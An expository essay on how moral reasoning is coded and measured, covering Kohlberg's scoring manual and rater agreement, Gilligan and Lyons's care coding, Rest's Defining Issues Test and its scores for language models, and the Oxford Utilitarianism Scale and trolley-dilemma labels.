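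The rater then looks for a manual entry on the same issue that makes the same point, and assigns that entry's stage. Theo Dawson, writing in the Jean Piaget Society's *Genetic Epistemologist*, reports 219 of these entries, called criterion judgments, for just two dilemmas, Heinz's and that of Joe, a boy whose father wants the money Joe has saved. The overall score can be a single stage or a mixture such as 2(3), which means mainly stage 2 with some stage 3.

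Kohlberg's group wrote these entries by a process they called bootstrapping. They took seven sets of interviews from a study that followed the same boys for years, assigned each interview an overall stage after long discussion, and used the boys' answers as the examples in the manual. A rater who matches answers to the entries well is therefore reproducing the group's own readings, whether or not those readings were correct.

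Kohlberg's group could check its scoring in a way that people who assign theory labels usually can't. If the stages are real, boys should move up through them as they get older. Dawson reports that earlier versions of the scoring, which relied more on particular philosophical ideas, didn't fit the way people developed, and that the group had to rework the criteria. Reworking the criteria to fit the trend also makes the trend weaker evidence for them, at least in the interviews used for the reworking. Language models aren't expected to move from one normative theory to another in a set order, so this kind of check can't reveal errors in a theory codebook.

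### An early list of theory-like reasons

The elements are the closest thing in the manual to theory labels. *Categorias de conteúdo moral*, a Portuguese handout from the University of São Paulo, reproduces Colby and Kohlberg's list of seventeen elements.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Normative order | Obeying or consulting persons or a deity; blaming or approving; retribution or excusing; having a right; having a duty |
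| Egoistic and social utilitarianism | Good or bad reputation; seeking reward or avoiding punishment; consequences for an individual; consequences for a group |
| Perfectionism | Upholding character; self-respect; serving a social ideal or harmony; serving human dignity and autonomy |
| Fairness | Weighing perspectives or taking another's role; reciprocity or desert; equity and fair procedure; social contract or free agreement |

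The groups resemble moral theories closely enough that the handout links them to philosophers: Kant to normative order, Bentham and Mill to utilitarianism, Aristotle and Plato to perfectionism, and Rawls to fairness. Several elements don't fit the philosophers they are linked to. Neither Bentham nor Mill thought an act was right because it protected one's reputation, and Kant argued at length against basing morality on obedience to a deity. The list groups human dignity, probably its most Kantian idea, with character. A sentence about dignity could therefore count as deontological on Madur's cue list and as closer to virtue ethics on Colby and Kohlberg's, even if everyone agreed on what the sentence meant.

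Colby and Kohlberg also distinguished between "modal" elements and final justifications, which theory codebooks could do too. The five elements of normative order are modal because they express the mood of a moral statement, as a claim about duty, rights or blame. A statement with none of them would not count as a moral judgment. The other twelve elements are the final justifications that a speaker offers. The word "duty" is therefore mostly a sign that someone is making a moral claim, and the rater has to look further for the reason. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that a parent's "primary moral duty" is to care for vulnerable children. The rater would treat "duty" as modal and look for what justifies it.

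Care is not one of the seventeen elements. Affiliation, like life, property and law, is one of the twelve values that serve as issues and norms. A rater can therefore record that an answer is *about* a relationship, but has no code for an answer that treats the relationship as the final reason.

### Correlation and agreement

The scoring drew heavy criticism early on. In *The Development of Moral Thought*, a 1974 review, Kurtines and Greif objected that Kohlberg's group had standardized neither the interview nor the scoring, and that researchers had published little evidence of reliability. If two laboratories scored by different rules, their results might differ because of the scoring rather than the people they interviewed.

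Standard Issue Scoring was largely an answer to this kind of criticism, with more explicit criteria and many more examples. Elm and Weber judge it "well within the limits of acceptable reliability", citing the correlations that Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Lieberman published in 1983. But a correlation is the wrong statistic for deciding whether raters assign the same label. It measures whether two raters give their higher scores to the same interviews, which they can do without ever giving an interview the same score.

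In an invented example, two raters score six interviews in half-stage steps.

| Interview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The raters never agree exactly, but their scores have a correlation of 0.85. If rater B had scored every interview exactly half a stage above rater A, the correlation would have been 1, still without a single match. The correlation also depends on which interviews are in the sample. Without interviews 1 and 2 it falls to 0.71, although the raters' scores for the other four are unchanged.

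In Dawson's study of expert scorers, eight people who had all published research with their methods scored up to 42 short passages from interviews about morality, the good life, the self and science. Two had studied with Kohlberg and used his system together with Cheryl Armon's related system for ideas about the good life. The other six used Michael Commons's Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System, which disregards the topic and grades an argument by how abstract its concepts are and how it connects them. For most pairs of scorers, the correlation between their scores was between 0.85 and 0.97.

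| Pairs of scorers | Within one stage | Within half a stage |
|---|---|---|
| The two trained by Kohlberg | 100% | 88.2% |
| Two complexity scorers (average) | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| One of each (average) | 97.6% | 71.4% |

(The article attributes the middle row to "Standard Issue raters", but there were only two of those and their figures appear separately, so it must mean the complexity scorers.)

In the pair that agreed least, the scorers were within half a stage of each other on only 42 percent of passages. Even these figures overstate agreement, because none of them counts only exact matches. The complexity scorers chose among eleven points spaced half a stage apart, so "within one stage" allows a gap of two points. Two people picking points at random would be that close about 40 percent of the time. Complexity scorers also gave a higher average score than the other group on 57 percent of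 passages and a lower one on 19 percent. A consistent difference like this reduces agreement but hardly affects the correlation.

The range of people interviewed also affects the correlation in real data. Dawson and two colleagues compared Kohlberg's scoring system with Commons's on 378 moral interviews and found a correlation of 0.92 after adjusting for measurement error. The interviewees were aged 5 to 86, and almost any scorer can tell a five-year-old's answer from an adult's. On a larger set of 637 interviews, the two systems agreed to within half a stage in 84 to 89 percent of cases from stage 3 upwards, but in only 50 to 61 percent below it.

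Theory labels have no order, so researchers who apply Kohlberg's methods to them should look for chance-corrected agreement on each label rather than rely on the well-known correlations.

### The same score for different reasons

Dawson also asked the scorers to think aloud. In one passage, a speaker says that life would be richer with an education because your mind would be open to more things. All eight scorers placed it at stage 3 or the equivalent, but for different reasons. Some considered what "richer life" and "open mind" meant. One noticed that the speaker thought of education as adding things to a life, not as transforming it. A complexity scorer treated the two phrases as abstract variables in a simple causal argument. But she also had to work out what "richer" meant, because reading it as being about money, as she first did, would have made the idea more concrete.

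Dawson sorts the criteria into three layers. Content is the presence of a particular idea, surface structure is a more general feature such as whose perspective the speaker takes, and core structure is the logical form of the argument. One scorer gave a passage stage 3 because its central concern was "care", a criterion based only on content. Another ruled out stage 4 for a passage about Heinz because the speaker had focused on character, whereas a stage 4 speaker would have focused on what is right. That scorer came close to assigning a theory label and then inferring the stage from it. Dawson noticed that some of the most experienced complexity scorers had become a bit "lazy" and relied on features that usually went with a stage instead of analysing the argument.

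Dawson concludes that all three systems mostly measure how complex an argument is, and estimates that this shared dimension explains over 80 percent of the variance between the scores. If so, Kohlberg's raters could agree very well without agreeing about anything specifically moral. The study is too small to prove this. Dawson admits that the interviewer's questions may have made the scorers' ratings more similar. The two scorers trained by Kohlberg had also helped to develop the systems and worked without the manuals, so their agreement doesn't show how well ordinary raters would do with a manual.

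Still, the think-aloud method would be easy to apply to theory labels. Two raters might both call GPT-5.5's answer to the switch case utilitarian, one because the answer treats the number of deaths as decisive and the other because it contains a number. Asking each rater to mark the words they based the label on would reveal this difference and take a few extra seconds per answer.

### Scoring the same interviews with two manuals

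In *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, a Syracuse University dissertation, Rupp (1996) tested how much labels depend on the details of the scoring manual. Rupp interviewed 70 high school students, 35 boys and 35 girls, scored the transcripts with the manual's 1979 edition, and rescored them several years later with the 1987 edition, which had revised the criterion judgments and added more.

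The level of moral reasoning changed for 48 percent of the students (57 percent of the boys and 40 percent of the girls). The biggest changes were at stage 3 and the transitional stage 2(3). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, even though nearly half the labels had changed.

The changes in scores can't all be attributed to the new manual, because Rupp did all the scoring and may have read the transcripts differently after several years of experience. Nobody knows how many scores would have changed if Rupp had used the 1979 manual twice. The study should have rescored half the transcripts with the old manual for comparison, or had new raters use both editions in random order. This comparison is much easier with model judges, because a researcher can run both codebooks on the same day with the same judge, and repeat each run to see how much the labels vary when the codebook stays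 the same.

Even if the manual accounts for only part of the change, studies that report "Kohlberg stages" may not be comparable if they used different editions of the manual. The same is true of papers that report "utilitarian" labels without publishing their codebooks.

### Gilligan's objection

Rupp was investigating a dispute about how women scored on Kohlberg's scale. Early studies had tended to put women at stage 3, which emphasizes relationships, and men at stage 4, which emphasizes law and order. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that the scale was at fault. According to *The moral justification scale*, her objection was that Kohlberg treated abstract, principled reasoning as the highest kind and so penalized people who focused on how a decision would affect relationships. Gilligan proposed two orientations, justice and care, and held that neither is a less developed form of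 the other.

Several features of the scoring fit this objection. Kohlberg built the stages on interviews with boys, the manual has no element for care, and one of Dawson's experts scored a passage at stage 3 because it was about care. These features don't establish that the scoring disadvantaged women, and Elm and Weber cite several reviews that generally support applying Kohlberg's theory to both sexes. But a scale that treats men and women equally can still give a low score to anyone who reasons from relationships.

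Nona Lyons, one of Gilligan's colleagues, developed a way to code the orientations directly. *Two Perspectives* presents two coding schemes that Lyons built from interviews with children, adolescents and adults. The first covers whether people describe themselves as separate from others or connected to them. With the second, a rater labels each consideration people raise in a moral decision as one of justice or care. In Lyons's sample of about thirty people aged 8 to 60, women and girls mostly raised considerations of care, while men and boys mostly raised considerations of justice.

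Coding each consideration separately, instead of labelling the whole answer, records the mix of orientations in an answer. Much of that advantage is lost if the researcher then reports only the more frequent orientation. A person with six care considerations and five justice considerations gets the same label as a person with eleven care considerations and no justice considerations, and recoding a single disputed consideration could reverse the first person's label. Raters also have to agree on where each consideration begins and ends before they can agree on how to code it.

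Lyons's "care" is also broader than care ethics. Mitchell Hamline's *Two moral frames chart* (2026), a summary from an American law school, reproduces Lyons's definition. A person with a morality of care sees moral problems as problems of relationships, and considers how to maintain connections between people, promote others' welfare, prevent harm to them or relieve their suffering. The last three are also utilitarian aims. If a rater treated any one of these considerations as sufficient, the remark that Nadia's brother "would be badly hurt" would count as care, even though it doesn't explain why it matters that he is her brother.

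### Whether an orientation belongs to the person

Calling a person "care-oriented" usually implies that they tend to reason that way on different occasions and about different problems. Walker, de Vries and Trevethan tested this in 1987 with 80 families. They interviewed a mother, a father and a child from each about hypothetical dilemmas and dilemmas from their own lives, then scored the answers for both stage and orientation. Most people reasoned at the same or an adjacent stage on both kinds of dilemma, but few were consistent in their orientation. Counting adjacent stages as consistent is lenient, so the contrast may be less sharp than this suggests. The content of the real-life dilemmas predicted orientation better than the speaker's sex did, with dilemmas about personal relationships drawing more care reasoning.

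Labeling a model from a handful of cases could be misleading even if the label for every answer is correct. Dilemmas about families would probably make a model look like a care ethicist, and dilemmas about trolleys would hide any tendency to reason that way. To describe the model, a researcher would have to vary the topic and report how the labels change with it.

Jaffee and Hyde's 2000 meta-analysis found small gender differences in moral orientation. Women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on care, and men scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than women on justice. If scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.28 means that the average woman scores higher on care than about 61 percent of men, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. This result is compatible with Gilligan's distinction between two kinds of consideration, but it leaves little support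 for the idea that each sex has its own kind of morality.

Unreliable measurement could have hidden a larger difference, because random error makes groups look more alike. *The moral justification scale* gives a rough idea of the size of this error. It replaces the raters with fixed answers to six short stories, two about justice, two about care and two mixed. When people took it again after about two weeks, their care scores correlated at only 0.61 with their first scores, and their justice scores at 0.69. With a reliability of 0.61, a true difference of 0.36 would show up as 0.28. Error of this size shrinks the gap somewhat, but correcting for it doesn't produce two distinct groups.

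### What carries over to language models

Researchers could use most of this procedure on model outputs with little change. Raters can train on practice answers, classify the topic separately from the reason, and compare each judgment with worked examples. The full 17 steps may not be necessary. James Weber shortened the matching stage of Kohlberg's procedure with an abbreviated guide, and Elm and Weber report high correlations between its results and those of the full method. However, a high correlation does not show how often the two methods assigned the same label.

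The codebook's examples should come from the kind of text the raters will label. Dawson attributes the poor agreement at the lowest stages to the age of Kohlberg's youngest subjects, who were 10 and already too advanced to supply good examples of those stages. A codebook whose examples all come from people could fail in the same way on model answers, which are often longer and more even-handed and use many terms from moral philosophy.

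Kohlberg's interviewers also asked what people *should* do, not what they would do or what others might think. Raters need to make the same distinction when a model surveys several theories before it answers. "A utilitarian would pull the lever" describes a view without endorsing it, and shouldn't count as a utilitarian reason unless the model goes on to rely on it. A related problem is what Dawson calls parroting, which is repeating a sophisticated idea without the reasoning that normally supports it. A follow-up question often reveals parroting in a child, but it may reveal less in a language model, which has been trained on many good answers to such questions.

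Probing is the hardest part of Kohlberg's interview method to apply to language models. The method depends on it, because a rater can't assign a stage to "it's against the law" until the speaker says why the law matters. A rater reading a stored reasoning trace can't ask. A researcher can question the model later, but the model may then construct a justification that played no part in its original answer. People do this too, so interview answers also need to be treated with caution.

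Weber found no difference in moral stage between a group of managers interviewed orally and a similar group who answered in writing. This might suggest that a live interviewer is unnecessary if the written version includes the follow-up questions, as Weber's did. But the study compared different managers, so it can't show that any one manager would have received the same stage in both formats.

The best substitute is to plan the probes before collecting the answers. When an interviewer questions a person, each question affects the answers to later ones. With a model, a researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation at the point where the model gives its verdict and asking a different follow-up question in each copy, like those for Nadia's adviser. Researchers can't do either with traces that someone else has already collected, so the codebook needs a label for answers that stop too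 soon to classify.

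## Tests without raters: the Defining Issues Test

The psychologist James Rest's Defining Issues Test, first published in 1974, avoids the problem of incomplete answers by having people evaluate prewritten questions instead of explaining their reasoning. They read a dilemma and 12 questions that someone deciding it might ask, then rate the importance of each question and rank the top four. A fixed key assigns each question to a kind of moral thinking, so a computer can score the test.

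Kohlberg compared the Defining Issues Test to alchemy because getting a measure of moral development from ratings and rankings seemed too good to be true. The title of *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) refers to his comparison. The test did remove disagreement between raters, since two scorers with the same answer sheet and key always reach the same score. But the test's designers still have to judge what each question represents, which they do once, when they write and key the questions.

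### Why Rest distrusted interviews

Interviews were slow to score, and Rest's group also doubted that people can observe how they reach moral judgments. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) point out in *DIT2* that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while Gilligan's sounded like gender feminists. In a third project, the interviewees said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all. Perhaps people repeat their understanding of current psychology, and psychologists then quote the answers that support their own theories.

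The group also thought that interviews underrate people who can't put their reasons into words. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) compare the task to remembering a telephone number from ten years ago, which is hard to recall but easier to pick from a list of five. Kohlberg's interviewers rarely found postconventional thinking (stages 5 and 6), which shows up much more often on Rest's test.

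### Computing a P score

The 1999 revision of the test, DIT2, has five stories. In one, Mustaq Singh, whose family is close to starving, thinks about stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it. Most of the questions belong to one of three groups. Personal-interest questions (Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3) are about what the characters stand to gain or lose and whom they love. Maintaining-norms questions (stage 4) are about law and social order. Postconventional questions appeal to ideals that people could share, debate and use to judge the law itself.

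Suppose that Ines, an invented respondent, ranks four of the questions about Mustaq like this. (Rest and colleagues print the story without its key, so the groups in the table follow their definitions.)

| Rank | Question, paraphrased | Group | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would stealing do more total good for everyone? | Postconventional | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Shouldn't people uphold the community's laws? | Maintaining norms | 3 | 0 |
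| 3 | Do the laws obstruct a basic claim that every member of society has? | Postconventional | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Isn't it natural for a loving father to steal? | Personal interest | 1 | 0 |

Ines gets 6 of the 10 available points. If she gets 3, 7, 4 and 5 on the other stories, her total is 25 out of 50, so her P score is 50. The score doesn't depend on whether she thinks Mustaq should steal the food.

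The questions are deliberately short and cryptic, so respondents have to fill in the meaning. Ines might have chosen the question about laws because she fears chaos, which fits stage 4. Or she might think that citizens owe obedience to laws they have fairly agreed on, which is closer to stage 5. Kohlberg's interviewer would have asked her which she meant. She gets no points under the key either way, so her score doesn't show whether she and the question's author understood it differently, whereas a disagreement between raters would have been visible.

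### N2 and the meaningless questions

The P score uses none of the ratings and ignores which lower-stage questions a person rejects. Rest's group noticed the cost of this in data from an ethics course for dental students. The students had come to rank postconventional questions higher, but they had also become more dismissive of simplistic ones. The N2 index captures both changes by adding a second component to the ranking score:

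discrimination = (mean rating of postconventional questions − mean rating of personal-interest questions) / standard deviation of those ratings

If 5 means "great importance" and Ines's mean ratings are 4.1 and 2.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2, her discrimination is (4.1 − 2.6) / 1.2 = 1.25. The scorer multiplies this by three, adds it to the ranking component, and rescales the result so that N2 has the same mean and spread as P. Someone with the same rankings who rated family affection almost as important as the common good would get a lower N2.

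In *Alchemy and Beyond*, N2 separated people with different levels of education better than P did, with an effect size of 1.29 against 0.85. The two indexes still correlate at about 0.95, so they usually rank people similarly.

Some respondents choose questions because they sound impressive. To catch them, the test includes a few meaningless questions, called M-items. One of the questions about Mustaq is almost certainly an M-item: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" The 1999 rules discard an answer sheet if M-items collect more than 10 ranking points over the five stories. If Ines ranked one first in three stories, they would collect 12 and she would be out. Other checks look for rankings that contradict the ratings, missing answers, and people who give nearly every question the same rating. (Rest's group had seen answer sheets on which people filled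 in the bubbles to draw Christmas trees.)

M-items detect respondents who favor impressive-sounding nonsense, but not those who favor meaningful items because they sound impressive. Such respondents will pass the check and probably score well, because a question about the basis for social cooperation sounds grander than one about a loving father. This weakness matters more for language models than for ninth-graders.

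### How reliable the scores are

Researchers usually report the test's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people score across the stories. In the *DIT2* study, alpha was 0.76 for P on the original six stories and 0.81 for N2 on the revised five. Rest and colleagues report that retest reliability is about the same. Shortening the original test to three stories lowers alpha for P to about 0.64.

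These figures are good enough for comparing groups, but an individual score is rough. With an alpha of 0.76 and the standard deviation of 17 that Rest and colleagues found, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, so Ines's score of 50 is compatible with a true score from 34 to 66. College seniors in the same study averaged 33.7, and graduate and professional students averaged 53.9.

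Alpha measures how consistent respondents are across stories, not whether the key is right. Some evidence supports the key. Davison, Robbins and Swanson, in *Stage structure in objective moral judgments*, analysed the answers of 160 students from junior high to graduate school. The correlations between stage scores roughly fitted an ordered sequence, in which neighbouring stages are more closely related than distant ones. Later analyses found that stages 2 and 3 formed a single factor, and Rest's group merged them.

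Rest and colleagues also report a significant correlation with Kohlberg's interview scores, though neither of their 1999 summaries gives its size. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the two methods agree, and they yield very different amounts of postconventional thinking.

### Whether the test measures politics

Emler, Renwick and Malone objected in 1983 that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". In their view, adults who score high on the test are further to the left than adults who prefer law and order, not more developed. Other researchers later had 75 politically active young adults complete a measure of moral reasoning twice, once from their own political perspective and once from an opposing one. They interpreted the results as support for Emler and his colleagues.

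In reply, Rest's group ran a regression to predict people's opinions on civil liberties, including free speech, abortion and the rights of the accused. The predictors were N2 scores, political identity on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and answers to a questionnaire on Christian fundamentalism. All three contributed independently, and N2 contributed the most, with a standardized weight of 0.48 against −0.23 for conservatism and −0.14 for fundamentalism. If the test measured only political identity, N2 should have added little to a regression that already included it.

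This shows that the test measures more than the label people choose for their own politics. But one five-point scale is a crude measure of ideology, and N2 could be picking up political differences that the scale misses. The outcome was also political. A test that predicts opinions on abortion and free speech better than "I am a liberal" does might simply be a better test of political ideology. (A narrower dispute is about measurement. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores*, based on 115 students, suggests that an earlier finding of political bias came from the seven-point scale that its authors, Fisher and Sweeney, had used.)

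Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow argued in 1995 that the Defining Issues Test is just another measure of verbal ability. Rest's group answered that, among 73 people, scores on it still correlated with libertarian attitudes at 0.36 after controlling for a standard ability test. That reply is reasonable for people, whose verbal ability varies for many reasons, but less reassuring for language models, which get both their verbal ability and their moral vocabulary from training on text.

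### A high score fits almost every theory

Suppose Ines swaps her first and third choices, so that the basic claim of every member of society comes first and total good comes third. She now looks more like someone who puts rights first than like a utilitarian, but her P score is still 50.

Philosophers criticized Kohlberg for taking sides by tying his highest stage to Rawls's theory of justice. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest's group therefore defines postconventional thinking so broadly that "nearly all modern philosophers" qualify, including Rawls, the communitarian Michael Walzer and the libertarian Robert Nozick. The ideals it accepts range from the greatest good for all to minimal rights for everyone. The main views it excludes are emotivism (on which moral claims only express approval or disapproval), Nietzsche's contempt for cooperation, and religious ethics based on a claim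 to know God's will. A high P score therefore can't support the label "utilitarian", "deontological" or "contractualist".

The test is not quite neutral between the theories, however. A care ethicist might well rank the question about the loving father first, and would get no points for it. Rating it highly would also lower her N2. Rest's group says the test covers "macromorality", the morality of laws and institutions, and not personal relationships, where loyalty and partiality are virtues. That is a fair limit, but it means a low score could come from self-interest, respect for the law or devotion to one's family.

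Researchers could get closer to a theory label by keeping the individual rankings. If a respondent consistently ranked questions about total good above questions about basic claims across many stories, that would be some evidence of utilitarian priorities. This approach would require a new scoring key and probably new stories, since most of the original stories have only three or four postconventional questions, and those weren't written to contrast theories.

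### Scores for language models

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, gave seven models five of the original stories and four new ones. GPT-4 had the highest average P score, 55.68, within the 53 to 63 range they cite for graduate students. GPT-3 had the lowest, 29.84.

These scores are hard to compare with human ones because random ranking produces scores close to those of some human groups. Random ranking gives an average score of 25 on a story with three postconventional questions and 33.3 on a story with four, or about 29 over the original six stories. In the *DIT2* study, ninth-graders averaged 23.0 and college freshmen 28.7, both slightly below chance, presumably because many of them preferred questions that weren't postconventional. GPT-3 reached a similar score by often picking the questions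 in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever their content.

Refusals also affect the averages. Tanmay and colleagues dropped the original story about a doctor and a dying patient because most of the models refused to answer it. PaLM-2, a Google model, also refused to answer the story about an escaped prisoner. Excluding the prisoner story for every model raises GPT-4's average from 55.68 to 58.81.

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave DIT2 to four chatbots in August 2025, ten times each.

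| Chatbot | P | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

All four score above the average for graduate and professional students in Rest's sample. Han and Chua suggest that differences in training explain why Claude's score fell between versions while ChatGPT's rose, but they didn't test this. They don't report results for the M-items, but each chatbot's personal-interest, maintaining-norms and P scores add to exactly 100. Unless Han and Chua rescaled them, no chatbot ever ranked an M-item among its top four.

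### Item order

Tanmay and colleagues used eight orders of the 12 questions and all six orders of the three possible verdicts, making 48 prompts per story. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Every model's scores still varied considerably from prompt to prompt, so much of the variation probably came from the order.

Han and Chua repeated the same prompts instead. Their standard deviations for P are small, between 1.1 and 2.9 points, but this shows only that the chatbots answer the same form consistently. A model that strongly favors questions in certain positions on the form could look just as stable. Researchers who use the test should shuffle the questions and report how much the score changes and whether the same questions still rank highest.

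### Exposure to the test

The official test must be bought, but much of its content is public, so a model trained today could have seen it. The Heinz dilemma appears in many textbooks, and the *DIT2* article prints the story about Mustaq with all its questions. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken* (2025) lists the test among the sources for the starting scenarios of a public dataset. Tanmay and colleagues wrote their four new stories partly to avoid this problem, but a model could have seen those too, because they printed them in their appendix and *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language* (2024) describes one of them again.

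In the 2023 results, most models did well on one old story and one new one. All the models did badly on two other old ones, and GPT-4 also did badly on a new one about a teacher who would have to hide his meat-eating from his vegetarian neighbours. These results don't show a simple advantage for familiar stories. But a model can benefit from its training even on a story it hasn't seen, because anyone who has read about Kohlberg knows that questions about principles count for more than questions about punishment.

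New stories therefore solve only part of the problem. Rest's group found them surprisingly easy to write, and the revised ones worked about as well as the originals. Researchers could also vary tone independently of content by writing postconventional questions in plain words and personal-interest questions in grand ones. If a model's P score then fell sharply, its original score had depended on style.

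Whoever writes new questions also has to assign them to stages. Tanmay and colleagues each assigned stages independently, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote any question on which they couldn't agree. This is sensible, but it guarantees agreement among the people who wrote the questions. A better test would be to give the finished questions to outsiders who know Kohlberg's stages and report Krippendorff's alpha for the stages they assign.

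### Rankings and free text

A model that ranks postconventional questions highly may not reason that way when it writes its own answers. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied written answers instead of using Rest's test. They collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas from 13 models and had model judges assign each response to a Kohlberg stage. The judges put 86 percent of the responses at stages 5 and 6, while the typical figure for human answers is about 20 percent.

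Rest expected people to recognize better arguments than they could produce. Language models can easily produce postconventional arguments, so his main reason for preferring multiple choice doesn't apply to them. The 86 percent can't be compared directly with a P score of about 60, because a P score is a share of ranking points, and even a perfectly postconventional respondent can run out of postconventional questions to rank. A proper comparison would give the same model the same stories in both formats.

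Kasat and colleagues also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of lower stages. They call this "moral decoupling" and treat it as incoherence. But a verdict alone has no stage in Kohlberg's theory, so calling a choice "lower-stage" requires a separate key that matches choices to stages. The apparent incoherence could come from that key instead of the model.

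The "utilizer" score from Rest's group is a more modest check of whether a person's reasons and choices fit. It compares the questions the person rates highly with the verdict they give. Someone who thinks the most important question about Heinz is whether people will uphold the law should usually say that he shouldn't steal the drug. Researchers who give a model the full test already collect both answers, so they could compute this score without a model judge.

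## Labels inferred from verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas

In most research on trolley problems, psychologists infer the theory label from the verdict alone. Being willing to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers counts as a "utilitarian" judgment, and refusing counts as a "deontological" one. Raters can't disagree about the label because there is no rationale to interpret. Studies that also sort written reasons do need raters or model judges. The label's validity is much less clear, since a verdict can fit several theories.

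Joshua Greene, the philosopher and psychologist whose brain-imaging work made these dilemmas popular, uses the narrower phrase "characteristically deontological" for a judgment that is easy to justify by rights or duties and hard to justify by its consequences. Refusing to push the stranger fits this definition, whatever the person was thinking. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, similarly call pushing characteristically utilitarian because it maximizes well-being for the larger number, and refusing characteristically deontological because it conforms to a norm against killing.

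Greene's theory is that refusals to sacrifice someone mostly come from quick emotional reactions, while utilitarian verdicts come from effortful reasoning. He therefore doesn't think that people who refuse are reasoning like Kant. The word "characteristically" in "characteristically deontological" marks this distinction, but many papers drop it.

### Whether people who would sacrifice one care more about everyone

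If willingness to push came from concern for the greater good, people who would push should also show that concern elsewhere. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested this in four online studies of Americans. Each participant judged four to eight dilemmas involving direct physical harm. In the table, a positive correlation means people who accepted the sacrifice scored higher on the other measure.

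| Study | People | Other measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Psychopathy | 0.29 |
| 1 | 194 | Leniency about business misconduct | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Belief that only self-interested action is rational | 0.16 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 |
| 2 | 283 | Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | −0.12 |
| 3 | 190 | Utilitarian views on poverty and climate change | 0.01 |
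| 4 | 232 | Choosing the greater good over self, family or country | 0.04 |

(The paper gives the last figure as −0.04, because it compares ratings of wrongness that run in opposite directions.)

Several of the measures of concern did correlate with each other. In the third study, people with more utilitarian views on poverty and climate change said they would give away more of the imagined bonus (r = 0.49). Their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas predicted neither. With 232 people, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17, so the samples were large enough to rule out a strong link.

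Some of the other findings are less clear. The association with psychopathy disappeared in the third study. In the fourth, people who would push were slightly more willing to put the greater good before family or country, for instance by saving a peace negotiator instead of their own mother. That correlation was 0.16, and it fell to 0.11 when Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy. They also let participants donate part of a real $1 bonus. Donations were not associated with responses to either the sacrificial or the "greater good" dilemmas, so this result doesn't count against the sacrificial dilemmas in particular.

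In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Guy Kahane explains the overall pattern by noting that a sacrificial dilemma only tests whether someone will override one conventional moral rule, and egoists reject many such rules, as utilitarians do. Participants in the second study accepted the sacrifice more often when it would also save their own lives (about 50 percent of the time, against 40 percent when it would save only others, if the paper's averages code "no" as 1 and "yes" as 2). That difference makes sense for an egoist but not for an impartial utilitarian.

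These correlations show that pushing is weak evidence of utilitarianism, though any particular person who would push may still be a utilitarian. Refusing is stronger evidence against it, because someone who judges each act by its effects and accepts the case as described has to push. The correlations don't carry over to language models, which don't have human personality differences. Researchers need to check for each model whether endorsing sacrifice goes with impartial concern in its answers.

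### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, divide utilitarianism into two parts. Impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's well-being matters equally and that we should make real sacrifices to promote it. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt innocent people when this does more good overall. They argue that trolley research had studied only instrumental harm, which is probably the less important part.

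The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures attitudes to beneficence and to harm separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about beneficence, such as the claim that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. Four are about harm, such as the claim that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

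In the general public, scores on beneficence and harm were independent, and people with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. In a sample of moral philosophers, the two scores were closely associated, presumably because philosophers who accept utilitarianism accept both of its implications. The single label "utilitarian" therefore suits philosophers better than it suits most people. Language models learn from text written by both groups, so it isn't obvious which pattern they will show.

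The beneficence score is less specific than its name suggests. According to *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, three of its five statements are about duties to help, one is that failing to help is as bad as harming, and only one is about impartiality between close and distant people. Someone who fully agreed with the other four and completely rejected impartiality would still average 5.8 out of 7. Kahane and colleagues also found that more religious people scored higher on beneficence, and many of them presumably accept duties to help strangers without accepting utilitarianism.

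### Process dissociation

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, accepting the harm also counts as rejecting the norm against it. A person who accepts it may care a lot about the five people saved or very little about the one harmed. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski separated these explanations with process dissociation, a technique from memory research, according to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*. They reasoned that endorsing either the utilitarian or the deontological principle doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the other, according to the review *To kill or not to kill*.

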